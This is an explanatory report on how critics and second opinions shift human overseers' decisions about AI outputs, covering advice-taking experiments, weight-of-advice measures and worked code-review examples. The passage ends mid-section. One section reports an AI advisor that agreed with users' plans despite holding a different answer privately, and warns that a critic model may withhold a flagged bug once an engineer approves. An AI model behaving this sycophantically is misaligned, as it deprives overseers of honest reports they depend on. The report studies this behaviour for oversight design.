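# When a second opinion changes an overseer's decision about AI outputs

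## Overseers, critics and how a change of mind is measured

Overseeing an AI system largely means making decisions about individual outputs, such as whether a piece of AI-written code can go into a product, whether a summary is accurate, or whether an answer is safe to send to a customer. The person or model that makes the final decision is the overseer. Overseers miss things, and a common remedy is a second opinion from a critic, another person or AI system that has examined the same output.

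A good critic may point out a flaw that the overseer missed, but a mistaken one may lead the overseer to abandon a correct decision. An overseer who ignores every critic gains nothing from them. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how often it changes the overseer's decision and how many of those changes are improvements. Psychologists have studied such changes of mind as "advice-taking" since the 1990s, and researchers who study how people use AI have borrowed their methods.

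An engineer who reviews an AI-written change to a company's payment software, and must approve it or send it back, is an overseer. The company could show the engineer a list of suspected bugs from a critique model, which is a model trained or prompted to point out flaws in an AI output. It could have several engineers review the change and then combine their judgments by vote, by discussion or through a final arbiter, which is called multi-rater review. Or it could hold a debate, in which one AI argues that the change is safe, another argues that it is not, and the engineer picks a side. The engineer still makes the final decision with a critique model or a debate, but no single reviewer does when several vote.

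The basic measurement is the same whichever arrangement the company picks. Someone records what the engineer thought before the second opinion and what they decided after it, then compares both with the truth about the code.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard laboratory version of this comparison is the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, answers a question alone, such as how far apart two cities are. The judge then sees an advisor's answer and answers the question again, free to keep the first answer, adopt the advisor's or settle somewhere in between. Most experiments repeat this over a series of questions. In this report, the judge corresponds to the overseer and the advisor to the critic.

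Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor design in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* to fill a gap between two bodies of research. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that most research on group decisions studied equal partners who decide together, while research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither covered cases where one person advises and another decides, such as a patient consulting a doctor or a manager listening to staff. Giving the two roles to different people and removing most of the social contact between them allowed researchers to isolate the effect of the advice.

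*Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, describes the judge-advisor structure as very similar to that of a person deciding with AI help. But in many of the classic judge-advisor experiments, as Treffenstädt points out, the advisor is only a series of computer-generated numbers or the recorded answers of earlier participants. A number comes without reasons, and an absent advisor cannot respond when the judge disregards the advice. Code critiques do include reasons, and advisors in a debate answer each other. The classic findings are therefore a better guide to how people treat a bare verdict than to how they treat an argument.

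### The weight of advice

Researchers usually express the influence of the advisor as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the engineer is initially 90% sure that the payment code is safe, and the critic puts the figure at 40%. After reading the critic's view, the engineer settles on 75%. The engineer has moved 15 of the 50 points between the two figures, so the weight is (75 − 90) / (40 − 90) = 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean that the engineer had not moved, and a weight of 1 that the engineer had adopted the critic's figure. An engineer who averaged the two opinions would have a weight of 0.5. Average weights near 0.3 are common in experiments with people. Psychologists call this pattern egocentric discounting because people give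 their own opinion more weight than equally good advice.

The weight measures how much influence the second opinion had, not whether that influence was good. If the code in the example was in fact safe, the engineer moved in the wrong direction, and a weight of 0 would have been better. The same weight can also block a release on one team and leave the decision unchanged on another, because teams may require different levels of confidence. If the engineer approves anything that is more likely safe than not, the final figure has to fall below 50% to change the decision, which in this example requires a weight above 0.8. If company policy requires 80% confidence, a weight just above 0.2 is enough.

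The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. An engineer who starts at 90%, hears 88% and ends at 85% gets a weight of 2.5, although the answer moved only five percentage points. Movement away from the advice gives a negative weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists who worked with AI predictions, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often force values outside the range from 0 to 1 into it, and that this can distort the average and mask the true size of the effect.

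They also describe an alternative that divides the size of the judge's movement by the sum of that movement and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the judge moved toward the advice or away from it. An engineer who starts at 90%, hears the critic's 40% and moves up to 100% has a weight of −0.2 on the usual formula. The alternative gives about 0.14, which looks like mild agreement with the critic.

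### Whether people move, and how far

An average weight can also hide very different behaviour. Two companies might each have ten engineers who start at 90% and hear 40% from the critic. In the first company, all ten move to 75%. In the second, seven stay at 90% and three move to 40%. The average weight is 0.3 in both. Yet if the engineers approve whatever they think is more likely safe than not, the first company gets ten approvals and the second gets seven approvals and three rejections.

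Real data look more like a mixture of the two companies than like either one. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, recruited more than 1,100 online workers for a set of judge-advisor experiments. In the main experiments, participants had to name the art period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or whether a person's income was above $50,000. They answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, saw advice on the same slider, and answered again. Some participants saw the advice labelled as AI and others as human, but both groups got the same advice, derived from the average answers of about 50 earlier human participants.

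The researchers counted someone as "activated" if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width in response to advice. This happened in 34% to 54.5% of responses, depending on the task and whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. In most conditions, then, participants usually left their answer roughly where it was. For paintings, the activation rate was 52.3% with the AI label and 46.0% with the human label, while for sarcasm it was 34.0% and 39.8%. Participants tended to believe that an AI would do better on art and that people would do better on sarcasm, and these beliefs predicted whether they were activated.

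When participants did change their answers, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the size of the change between advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as human in any of the four tasks. In their activation-integration model, a person first decides whether to use the advice (activation) and then how much to change the answer (integration), and different factors affect the two steps. Participants were more likely to change their answer if they were unsure of it or saw confident advice.

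A smaller test, in which 37 dermatologists judged whether a skin lesion needed a biopsy, had a similar result. They changed only about 30% of their responses. More experienced doctors were less likely to change a response, but experience had no significant effect on the size of the change. With so few doctors, this is weak evidence that experience doesn't affect the size.

In a 2026 conference abstract, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues report a meta-analysis with a similar logic and far more data, with over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. In their "dual-hurdle" model, people first choose whether to decline the advice (a weight of 0), adopt it (a weight of 1) or compromise. The model then estimates how far people go only if they compromise. The activation-integration model is slightly different because it treats full adoption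 as one end of a scale rather than as a separate decision.

Compromise was the most common strategy, and full adoption was relatively rare. But results varied a great deal across studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised, so it is risky to apply an average from one setting to another. The distinction also matters for design, because failing to engage with advice and giving it little weight call for different remedies. If most engineers never engage with the critic's comments, a more accurate critic will change little. If they engage but adjust their confidence by only a few points, the problem is how they combine the critic's view with their own.

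### Accept-or-reject decisions

Approving code is a yes-or-no decision, so researchers can't measure how far an overseer's answer moved. Treffenstädt explains that for such decisions, researchers usually calculate the share of final decisions that match the advice. This measure is coarse because its precision depends on the number of decisions. It also doesn't distinguish people who followed the advice from people who agreed with it from the start.

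A cleaner measure looks only at disagreements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human recommendation, so reliance is undefined when the two match. The experiment in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) similarly showed participants the advice only when it contradicted their first decision. In a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed a decision after hearing advice that confirmed it. The sample is small, and confirmation may still make people more confident, but it seems unlikely to reverse their decisions often. Many code critics work much like this experiment, commenting only when they find a problem.

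When an overseer and a critic disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. This leaves four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out for AI advice:

| First decision | Critic | Overseer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes | Beneficial revision |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes | Harmful revision (over-reliance) |
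| Right | Wrong | Keeps | Correct decision stands |

A beneficial revision is a change from a wrong decision to a right one after advice, and a harmful revision is the opposite. Over-reliance and under-reliance are slightly wider terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure them, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. An overseer who was wrong at the start and then accepted a critic's incorrect confirmation has also over-relied by this definition, even though the decision did not change.

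In the code example, an engineer can rely too much on either the coding system or the critic. The first happens when the engineer approves a buggy change because the AI usually writes good code, and the second when the engineer sends back a sound change because the critic raised a false alarm. A measure that combines the two could stay the same while one problem replaces the other.

Experts do make harmful revisions. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. Their overall performance improved with the AI, but in about 7% of cases an inaccurate prediction overturned a correct assessment. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found similar rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors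 larger. The 7% may somewhat overstate the AI's influence, because all the second assessments were made with AI help and experts can also contradict themselves over two weeks without any advice.

### The same critic in two workloads

Whether beneficial revisions outnumber harmful ones depends partly on how many of the outputs are wrong. Suppose the engineer reviews 1,000 AI-written changes, of which 200 contain a serious flaw. The engineer accepts 95% of the sound changes and rejects 40% of the flawed ones. That makes 760 correct acceptances and 80 correct rejections, or 84% accuracy.

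Now a critic comments on the changes the engineer has accepted. In response, the engineer sends back half of the 120 flawed changes (60 beneficial revisions) and 5% of the 760 sound ones (38 harmful revisions). The net gain is 22 correct decisions, and accuracy rises to 86.2%.

Now suppose the coding system improves, so that only 50 of the 1,000 changes are flawed. The engineer and the critic behave as before.

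| | 200 flawed | 50 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the critic | 84% | about 92.3% |
| Beneficial revisions | 60 | 15 |
| Harmful revisions | 38 | about 45 |
| Accuracy after the critic | 86.2% | about 89.2% |

The critic now lowers accuracy by about three percentage points because there are fewer flaws to find and more sound changes to raise false alarms about. At these rates, the break-even point is about 137 flawed changes in 1,000. A critic that improved accuracy when the coding system was poor can lower it as that system gets better, even if the critic has not got worse.

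Accuracy, however, counts both kinds of error equally, and in payment software they are not equally bad. Even in the second workload, the critic halves the number of flawed changes that get through, from 30 to 15, but it also leads the overseer to reject about 45 sound changes. The critic is still worth having if a missed flaw does more than about three times as much harm as a needless rejection, which seems an easy condition to meet for software that moves money. In the first workload, with 60 beneficial and 38 harmful revisions, the critic does net damage if a needless rejection does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a missed flaw. That might be so where flaws are trivial and delays are expensive.

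The revision counts also don't show how much of the gain came from the critic and how much from the engineer. The critic might have objected to 60 of the missed flaws and persuaded the engineer every time, or objected to all 120 and persuaded the engineer half the time. Suppose that, in the first workload, it objected to 90 of the 120 missed flaws and to 95 of the 760 sound changes. An engineer who accepted every objection would have made 90 beneficial and 95 harmful revisions, and accuracy would have fallen slightly, to 83.5%. An engineer who accepted only the correct objections would have reached 93%. The actual accuracy was 86.2%, so in this example all of the gain comes from the engineer's partial ability to tell good objections from bad ones.

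*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses two measures of how well a person tells useful corrections from misleading ones. Relative AI reliance is the share of useful corrections that the person accepts, here 60 out of 90, or 67%. Relative self-reliance is the share of misleading corrections that the person resists, here 57 out of 95, or 60%. Both should be reported, because an overseer could score perfectly on the first by accepting every correction, or on the second by rejecting every one.

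### What a sound test needs

These figures can be calculated only if the overseer commits to a judgment before seeing the critic's view. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains why, using numerical predictions. A person whose final answer is close to the model's may have moved a long way towards it, or may have started close and not moved, and only their initial answer shows which. The equivalent in code review is a provisional verdict that the engineer enters before the critic's comments appear.

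A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of advice from the effect of thinking twice. A test also needs a control group that reconsiders without advice. This control is especially important when the overseer is a language model, since such models may change an answer merely because someone asks them to look again.

In an experiment by Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), reported in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, students estimated flight distances between European capitals twice. Some received advice from earlier participants between the two estimates, while a control group made both alone. Reconsidering did not make the control group more accurate. In the main phase, its average error was about 70% of the true distance on the first estimate and about 71% on the second. The advised students' average error on the second estimate was about 43%, which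 was 28 percentage points lower than the control group's.

Learning accounted for 83% of that 28-point lead, as students picked up from earlier advice what a plausible distance looked like. Their first estimates in the same phase, made before they saw any advice on the distance in question, were already off by only about 47%. Revising those estimates towards the advice accounted for the other 5 points or so. A second experiment, in which students estimated the weights of household objects, gave a similar split when the advice came from the best advisor, with 84% from learning and 16% from revision. With the worst advisor, final estimates were no better than first ones and on average slightly worse.

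Schultze and colleagues would have attributed the whole lead to revision if they had not recorded first estimates. Without the control group, they would have seen the 5 points but had much less reason to suspect that the advice had done anything more. It is uncertain whether reading fifty critiques would similarly make an engineer better at finding bugs unaided. Distances share a scale on which people can recalibrate after a few examples, whereas software flaws are much more varied.

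Finally, a test needs outputs whose correctness the experimenters know independently of both the overseer and the critic. Otherwise, they can see that the critic changed the overseer's mind but not whether the change was an improvement, and they may mistake growing agreement between the two for growing accuracy. Experimenters can get such outputs by planting known bugs in otherwise sound code. This also lets them choose how many outputs are flawed, which can mislead them.

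With the rates from the example above, accuracy would rise from 67.5% to about 80% on a test set in which half of the changes are flawed. The same critic would lower accuracy by three points if only one change in twenty were flawed. It is therefore safer to report revision rates separately for sound and flawed outputs, then apply them to the mix the overseer will face. This still assumes that people treat advice the same way whether flaws are rare or common. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* examines how such imbalances affect reliance.

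## How far people move towards advice, and how far they should

The engineer in the payment-software example gave the critic's view a weight of 0.3 rather than the 0.5 of a simple average. How much the engineer loses by giving the critic less than equal weight depends on how good the critic is, whether the critic and the engineer tend to make the same mistakes, and whether the task calls for an estimate or a verdict. The loss can be much larger for verdicts.

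### Typical weights

In a 2006 review, Bonaccio and Dalal put the usual weight of advice at 0.2 to 0.3. A 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, which pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, found a higher average of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) report both estimates in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*. The true average may be somewhat lower, because there were signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Recording negative weights as zero also pushes the average up.

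Participants moved 48% of the way towards advisors whom the experimenters had presented as good, 37% towards those described neutrally and 32% towards those presented as poor. A bad reputation therefore reduced an advisor's influence only slightly compared with no reputation. The accuracy of the advice did not independently predict its weight, and neither did the participants' age, gender or culture. However, only about a third of the effect sizes came with usable information on accuracy. When people knew little about the advisor, they moved 55% of the way on matters of opinion or forecasting but only 35% on questions with a definite answer, which would include whether a piece of code contains a bug.

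Most of these experiments involved students, small sums of money and an advisor they never met. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a setting with far higher stakes, the Norwegian television show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"). A contestant estimates odd quantities, such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and competes against the viewers' average answer for up to 100,000 kroner, or about $10,000. During a game, the contestant can ask for one estimate from friends or family, one from celebrities in the studio and one from the average viewer in the contestant's home town, and can revise their own answer after each.

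The 49 contestants gave the advice an average weight of 0.58. They rejected it outright 12% of the time, compared with 25% to 60% in several laboratory studies, and adopted it outright 22% of the time, compared with 2% to 13%.

Money alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the weight was unrelated to the amount at stake in the final round. The contestants also faced very uncertain tasks, had asked for the advice themselves and often had to respond to their advisors on live television, where ignoring a friend is awkward. An observational study can't separate these influences. But Løhre and Halkjelsvik also cite an experiment in which family doctors estimated the probability of cancer in hypothetical patients, then saw an algorithm's estimate and gave it an average weight of 0.54. Egocentric discounting is common, but a company should not assume that its own reviewers do it unless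 it has measured this.

### Knowledge and distance

People who know more about a question discount advice more. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The advice came from other students, and participants earned a small bonus for accurate final answers. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had an average below 0.5. The half whose first answers were more accurate gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33.

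A second experiment, with 48 students, varied the distance between the advice and the student's first answer. For each question, a computer chose the advice from 120 earlier answers so that it was, on average, 24, 50 or 94 years away from the student's first answer.

| Weight of advice | Near (24 years) | Intermediate (50 years) | Far (94 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
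| Less knowledgeable students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The more knowledgeable students gave far advice about half the weight of near advice, while the others showed no clear pattern. Yaniv suggests that people who are usually close to the truth assume a distant answer is the advisor's mistake, while people who know they are guessing suspect their own answer. The knowledgeable students still moved further towards far advice than near advice. A weight of 0.17 on advice 94 years away is a shift of about 16 years, while a weight of 0.33 on advice 24 years away is a shift of about 8.

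In six later experiments, reported in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that people gave less weight to very close and very distant advice than to advice in between. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed their data and found the same pattern. Giving little weight to close advice does little harm, because the advice is already near the person's own estimate. People may also use close advice to become more confident in their answer without changing it.

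Discounting advice that is far from one's own opinion is more worrying for oversight. If an experienced engineer rates a change as almost certainly safe and the critic rates it as almost certainly unsafe, one of them has made a serious mistake. An engineer who behaves like Yaniv's knowledgeable students will tend to assume that it was the critic. That will often be correct if the engineer is the better judge, but it also lets the engineer's worst errors go uncorrected.

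### The best weight on a critic

The best weight can be calculated if both people make unbiased estimates of some quantity, meaning that neither tends to err in a particular direction. Let s_o be the standard deviation of the overseer's errors, s_c that of the critic's errors and r the correlation between them. If the critic gets weight w, the final error is (1 − w) times the overseer's error plus w times the critic's. Its variance is

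V(w) = (1 − w)² s_o² + w² s_c² + 2w(1 − w) r s_o s_c

The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w) s_o² + 2w s_c² + 2(1 − 2w) r s_o s_c = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives the best weight:

w = (s_o² − r s_o s_c) / (s_o² + s_c² − 2 r s_o s_c)

*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the version for independent errors, where r = 0 and the formula reduces to s_o² / (s_o² + s_c²). If the overseer's error variance is then three times the critic's, the critic should get a weight of 0.75. If the two are equally skilled, the best weight is 0.5 at any correlation below 1.

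An overseer who gives advice somewhat less weight than 0.5 loses little accuracy. If the overseer and the adviser are equally skilled and make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, averaging their judgments reduces the variance to 0.50. A weight of 0.3 reduces it to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which achieves 84% of that reduction. The meta-analytic average weight of 0.39 achieves 95%.

After receiving advice, the students in Yaniv's first experiment reduced their average error from 56 to 45 years. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, whereas Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Yet raising every weight by 0.17 would have reduced the final errors by only a few per cent more, a difference that was not statistically significant.

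The 84% figure assumes that the overseer moves 30% of the way every time. If the average of 0.3 instead comes from ignoring seven critiques in ten and fully adopting the other three, the error variance stays at 1 unless the overseer is good at picking which critiques to adopt. Yaniv's students fell between these extremes. They gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less in 58% of cases and about 0.7 or more in 22%.

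The extra error from a low weight also depends on the critic's skill and the correlation. In the table below, the overseer's initial error variance is again 1.

| Critic's error spread, relative to overseer's | Correlation of errors | Best weight | Error variance at weight 0.3 | Error variance at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Same | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
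| Half | 0 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Double | 0 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Double | 0.5 | 0 | 1.27 | 1.00 |

Discounting advice loses the most accuracy when the critic is clearly better than the overseer. If the critic's errors are half as large as the overseer's and independent of them, an overseer who gives the critic's answer a weight of 0.3 gets only about 61% of the possible reduction in mean squared error. If the errors are instead moderately correlated, the overseer should adopt the critic's answer outright. But when the critic's errors are twice as large and moderately correlated with the overseer's, even a weight of 0.3 makes the overseer less accurate.

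The second row shows why giving advice more weight does not correct shared errors. Contestants on the game show gave advice plenty of weight, but their average error hardly changed. Contestant and advisor erred on opposite sides of the truth in only 30 of 147 cases, whereas independent, unbiased estimates would do so about half the time. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, that rate implies a correlation of about 0.8, at which averaging shrinks the spread of errors by only 5%. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found that averaging every first answer with the advice would have reduced the average error by a similar proportion, from 22% of the answer scale to 21%. In Yaniv's third experiment, the computer created advice by raising or lowering the student's own answer by a fixed number of years. This advice kept most of the student's error and produced no significant gain in accuracy.

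Overseers rarely know the quantities in the formula, so Bednarik and Schultze also calculated what happens when a judge misjudges the difference in skill. If the overseer and critic are equally accurate but the overseer believes the critic's error variance is three times their own, the overseer gives the critic a weight of 0.25, and the combined estimate has an error variance of 0.625 instead of 0.50. Simple averaging does better than this kind of weighting when the two have similar skill and the overseer judges the difference poorly. If their errors are independent, averaging also beats ignoring the critic unless the critic's error variance is more than three times the overseer's. Averaging is therefore a fairly safe rule for numerical estimates when nobody has measured who is more accurate.

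### When the overseer must accept or reject

With a verdict, however, a partial move towards the advice can have no effect. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a code change is flawed, and the critic puts the chance at 80%. If the engineer gives the critic's estimate a weight of 0.3, their own estimate rises to 31%. An engineer who rejects only changes that are more likely flawed than not would still approve this one, as they would have without the critic. The weight has to exceed (50 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 0.57, to change the verdict. Even an engineer who averaged the two estimates would end at 45% and approve the change.

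A more confident critic would not help either. Even if the critic were certain of the flaw, an engineer who gave its opinion a weight of 0.3 would put the chance of a flaw at only 37%. At that weight, a critic can overturn an approval only if the engineer initially put the chance of a flaw above about 29%, or above 18% at a weight of 0.39. The critic can therefore change only decisions the engineer already had some doubt about. Flaws the engineer confidently missed get through, and these are where the company most needs a second opinion. Giving the critic so little weight does, however, protect sound code from its confident false alarms.

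The formula for estimates doesn't show how far the engineer should have moved, because the two probabilities already include what each person knows about how common flaws are. Suppose both know that one change in five is flawed, both are well calibrated, and each has looked at evidence unrelated to the other's. The engineer's odds of a flaw are 1 to 9, the critic's are 4 to 1, and the odds before either looked were 1 to 4. The correct combination multiplies the two opinions and divides by the starting odds, which would otherwise count twice: (1/9 × 4) / (1/4) = 1.78, or a probability of 64%. Moving from 10% to 64% gives the critic a weight of 0.77, and the engineer should reject the change. If half of all changes were flawed, the same two opinions would combine to 31%, and the engineer would have been right to move only 30% of the way.

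Often the critic gives only a verdict, with no probability. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this situation with signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how well people separate two kinds of event. Much like the two reliance measures described earlier, the model uses the rates at which people follow correct advice (the hit rate) and incorrect advice (the false alarm rate) when the AI disagrees with them. These rates also reflect whether a person generally leans towards or against advice. If the person and the AI are about equally accurate, it is best not to lean either way. Leaning towards the AI's advice improves performance if the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt performance if it is less accurate.

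Suppose the engineer and the critic are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so accuracy is 80% whether the engineer always gives way or never does. The engineer's accuracy improves only if they can tell good objections from bad ones. Averaging estimates, by contrast, reduces error even if the overseer doesn't know whose is closer.

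Now suppose the critic is right 90% of the time. An engineer who always gave way would be too. One who gave way to 30% of objections, chosen at random, would be right 83% of the time and get only 30% of the available gain. A weight of 0.3 could capture most of the benefit with estimates, but with verdicts, an engineer who can't tell which objections are right loses benefit in proportion to the number they ignore.

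### Why people discount advice

Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not those for the advisor's. This fits his finding that knowledgeable students discounted advice more, since they presumably had more reasons to recall. It also fits his third experiment, in which students gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth than to advice that pointed away from it. They may have remembered something that supported the better advice.

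But direct tests give this explanation little support. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, collected people's estimates and later showed them again beside an advisor's, secretly swapping the labels on some questions. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter by Jaquiery, reports that participants then put more weight on the advisor's number, which they took to be their own. If they had been relying on remembered reasons, they should have found their real estimate more convincing under either label. The result suggests that people favour an opinion partly because they believe it is theirs. Soll and Mannes nevertheless concluded that neither access to reasons nor an inflated belief in one's own judgment adequately explains the pattern.

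*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used time pressure to test whether people favour their own answer because they go back over the arguments for it. If they do, having less time should weaken the effect, but it did not. Yaniv's account may still explain why discounting varies with knowledge, even if it can't explain why people discount advice at all.

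Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and adjust too little. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, participants estimated the calories in foods with the help of other people's opinions. Those who had no basis for an opinion of their own weighted the others' opinions evenly and gave more accurate estimates than those who had one. Soll and Mannes similarly found that people tended to average two estimates made by others but often ignored advice when revising their own. Anchoring predicts both results, but the other explanations fit them equally well, because someone without an opinion has no reasons of their own to recall and no cause to trust themselves over an advisor.

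*Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it than when people answered first. Anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first number seen, would instead pull their answers towards the advice. It also doesn't explain why an advisor's reputation should matter. Repetition, a related effect, may still play a part. Trouche and colleagues found that people gave more weight to opinions they had seen repeatedly, and participants in a typical experiment come up with their own answer and then see it again next to the advice.

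Trouche and colleagues favour distrust. An advisor's interests rarely match the listener's perfectly, so a general wariness towards advice would be useful even if it sometimes wastes good information. Several experiments show that suspicion does lower the weight of advice:

- Jaquiery gave participants equally accurate advice on historical dates from two advisors, one described as always helpful and the other as sometimes misleading. Even among pieces of advice that participants themselves had rated as honest, the average weight was 0.67 for the first advisor and 0.48 for the second. Only 17 participants remained in the analysis, but a version with 46 participants and two groups of advisors gave a similar result, 0.55 against 0.44.
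- Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*, had pairs of players answer the same questions in turn. When the players were competing, advice was least honest, and information from the other player had the least influence.
- Oktar (2025) tested 626 and 555 participants on financial, property and medical scenarios. They discounted advice when the speaker stood to gain from manipulating them, but less so if the speaker seemed benevolent.

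Distrust also helps explain the distance effect. In Jaquiery's first experiment, participants largely followed advice from the helpful advisor that they considered honest, however far it was from their own answer. When distant advice came from the suspect advisor, they more often called it deceptive and kept their answer. Distance may therefore not reduce the weight people give to advice when they trust its source.

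These experiments don't show that distrust causes the discounting seen in ordinary studies, where the advisor is another student with nothing to gain. Distrust also doesn't explain why more knowledgeable people discount advice more. In a 2011 online discussion of the calorie study, Yaniv proposed testing the theory more directly by paying advisors according to how well the judge does and seeing whether the discounting disappears. Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the time-pressure study, replied that if the discounting persisted, the human mind might not be equipped for situations in which interests coincide perfectly. That may be true, but it makes the evolutionary version of the theory hard to refute.

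Jaquiery argues that discounting advice can be reasonable even if it looks wasteful in the laboratory, because people bring habits from a world in which advice is sometimes bad. *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* simulated populations of 1,000 agents over 100 generations. Each agent made 60 estimates, combined each with another agent's advice at a fixed weight, and was more likely to pass on that weight if its estimates were accurate. With honest and equally good advice, longer runs settled at a weight of 0.5. When a small share of the advice was extreme and misleading, or when all advice was slightly noisier than an agent's own estimate, agents evolved to discount it. Misleading advice in 0.6% to 0.9% of cases lowered the weight on advice to 0.2 to 0.3, about the level in many experiments.

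The direction of this result makes sense, but its size is hard to reconcile with the best-weight formula. The simulation shifted misleading advice by three standard deviations of the advisor's usual error. With shifts of that size, the formula gives a best weight of 0.25 only if at least one piece of advice in seven is misleading. If only 1% were misleading, the best weight would still be about 0.47. Jaquiery points out that the result depends on how extreme the bad advice is, and that more plausible deception would have to be more common to have the same effect. The simulation therefore supports some caution towards an unknown advisor, but it's weak evidence that 0.3 is the right weight.

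A third version of the simulation involved no deception or incompetence, but some agents expressed their confidence more strongly than others, and each read advice as if the advisor shared its scale. Discounting evolved here too. The problem could easily arise in code review, where a critic's "80%" may mean something different from the engineer's. Jaquiery ran two experiments to test whether people trust advice more once they know how an advisor expresses confidence. Neither showed that they do, although Jaquiery suspects that the design was at fault. A company can deal with the mismatch more directly by recording how often the critic's 80% warnings are right and showing engineers that figure instead.

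## Choosing a critic and checking its independence

How much an overseer should revise their judgment depends on the critic, and the company can choose one or more colleagues or AI systems for that role. Overseers' opinions about AI advice probably affect the final decision less than whether the critics make the same mistakes as each other or as the system that wrote the code.

### Whether people move more for an AI or a human

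In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and a control group decided alone. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money.

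Participants rated the AI advisors as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, by roughly 0.9 to 1 standard deviation on each scale. But there were no statistically significant differences in their average donations, which were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. Only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they were talking to a person, but the donation result was the same when the researchers looked at only those who did.

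One likely reason is that the two kinds of advisor recommended almost the same thing. When they suggested an amount, it averaged about £37 for the AI and £36 for the humans. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations and the humans did so in 47%, but both almost never challenged it outright. The AI had accommodated the user in these conversations. When the researchers put the donation question to it directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.

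The experiment therefore shows that people can like an advisor more without following it more, but it provides little evidence about a critic whose job is to object. A donation also has no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether a change was beneficial or harmful. But the gap between the model's private answer and its advice is a useful warning for code review. A model that reliably flags a bug when it hasn't heard anyone's opinion may be less likely to report it once an engineer has said the code looks fine.

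Earlier studies disagreed about whether people prefer advice from humans or algorithms. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion", which found that people forgive errors by AI less readily than errors by humans. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic advice. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is the choice an overseer faces. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

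*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile the two findings with a meta-analysis of 163 studies and 82,078 participants. People slightly favoured AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal touch. Otherwise they favoured humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. Finding bugs seems to need no personal touch, so engineers' preference would depend largely on whether they think the AI is better at it than their colleagues. The preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did.

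Studies that measure behaviour more directly find smaller differences:

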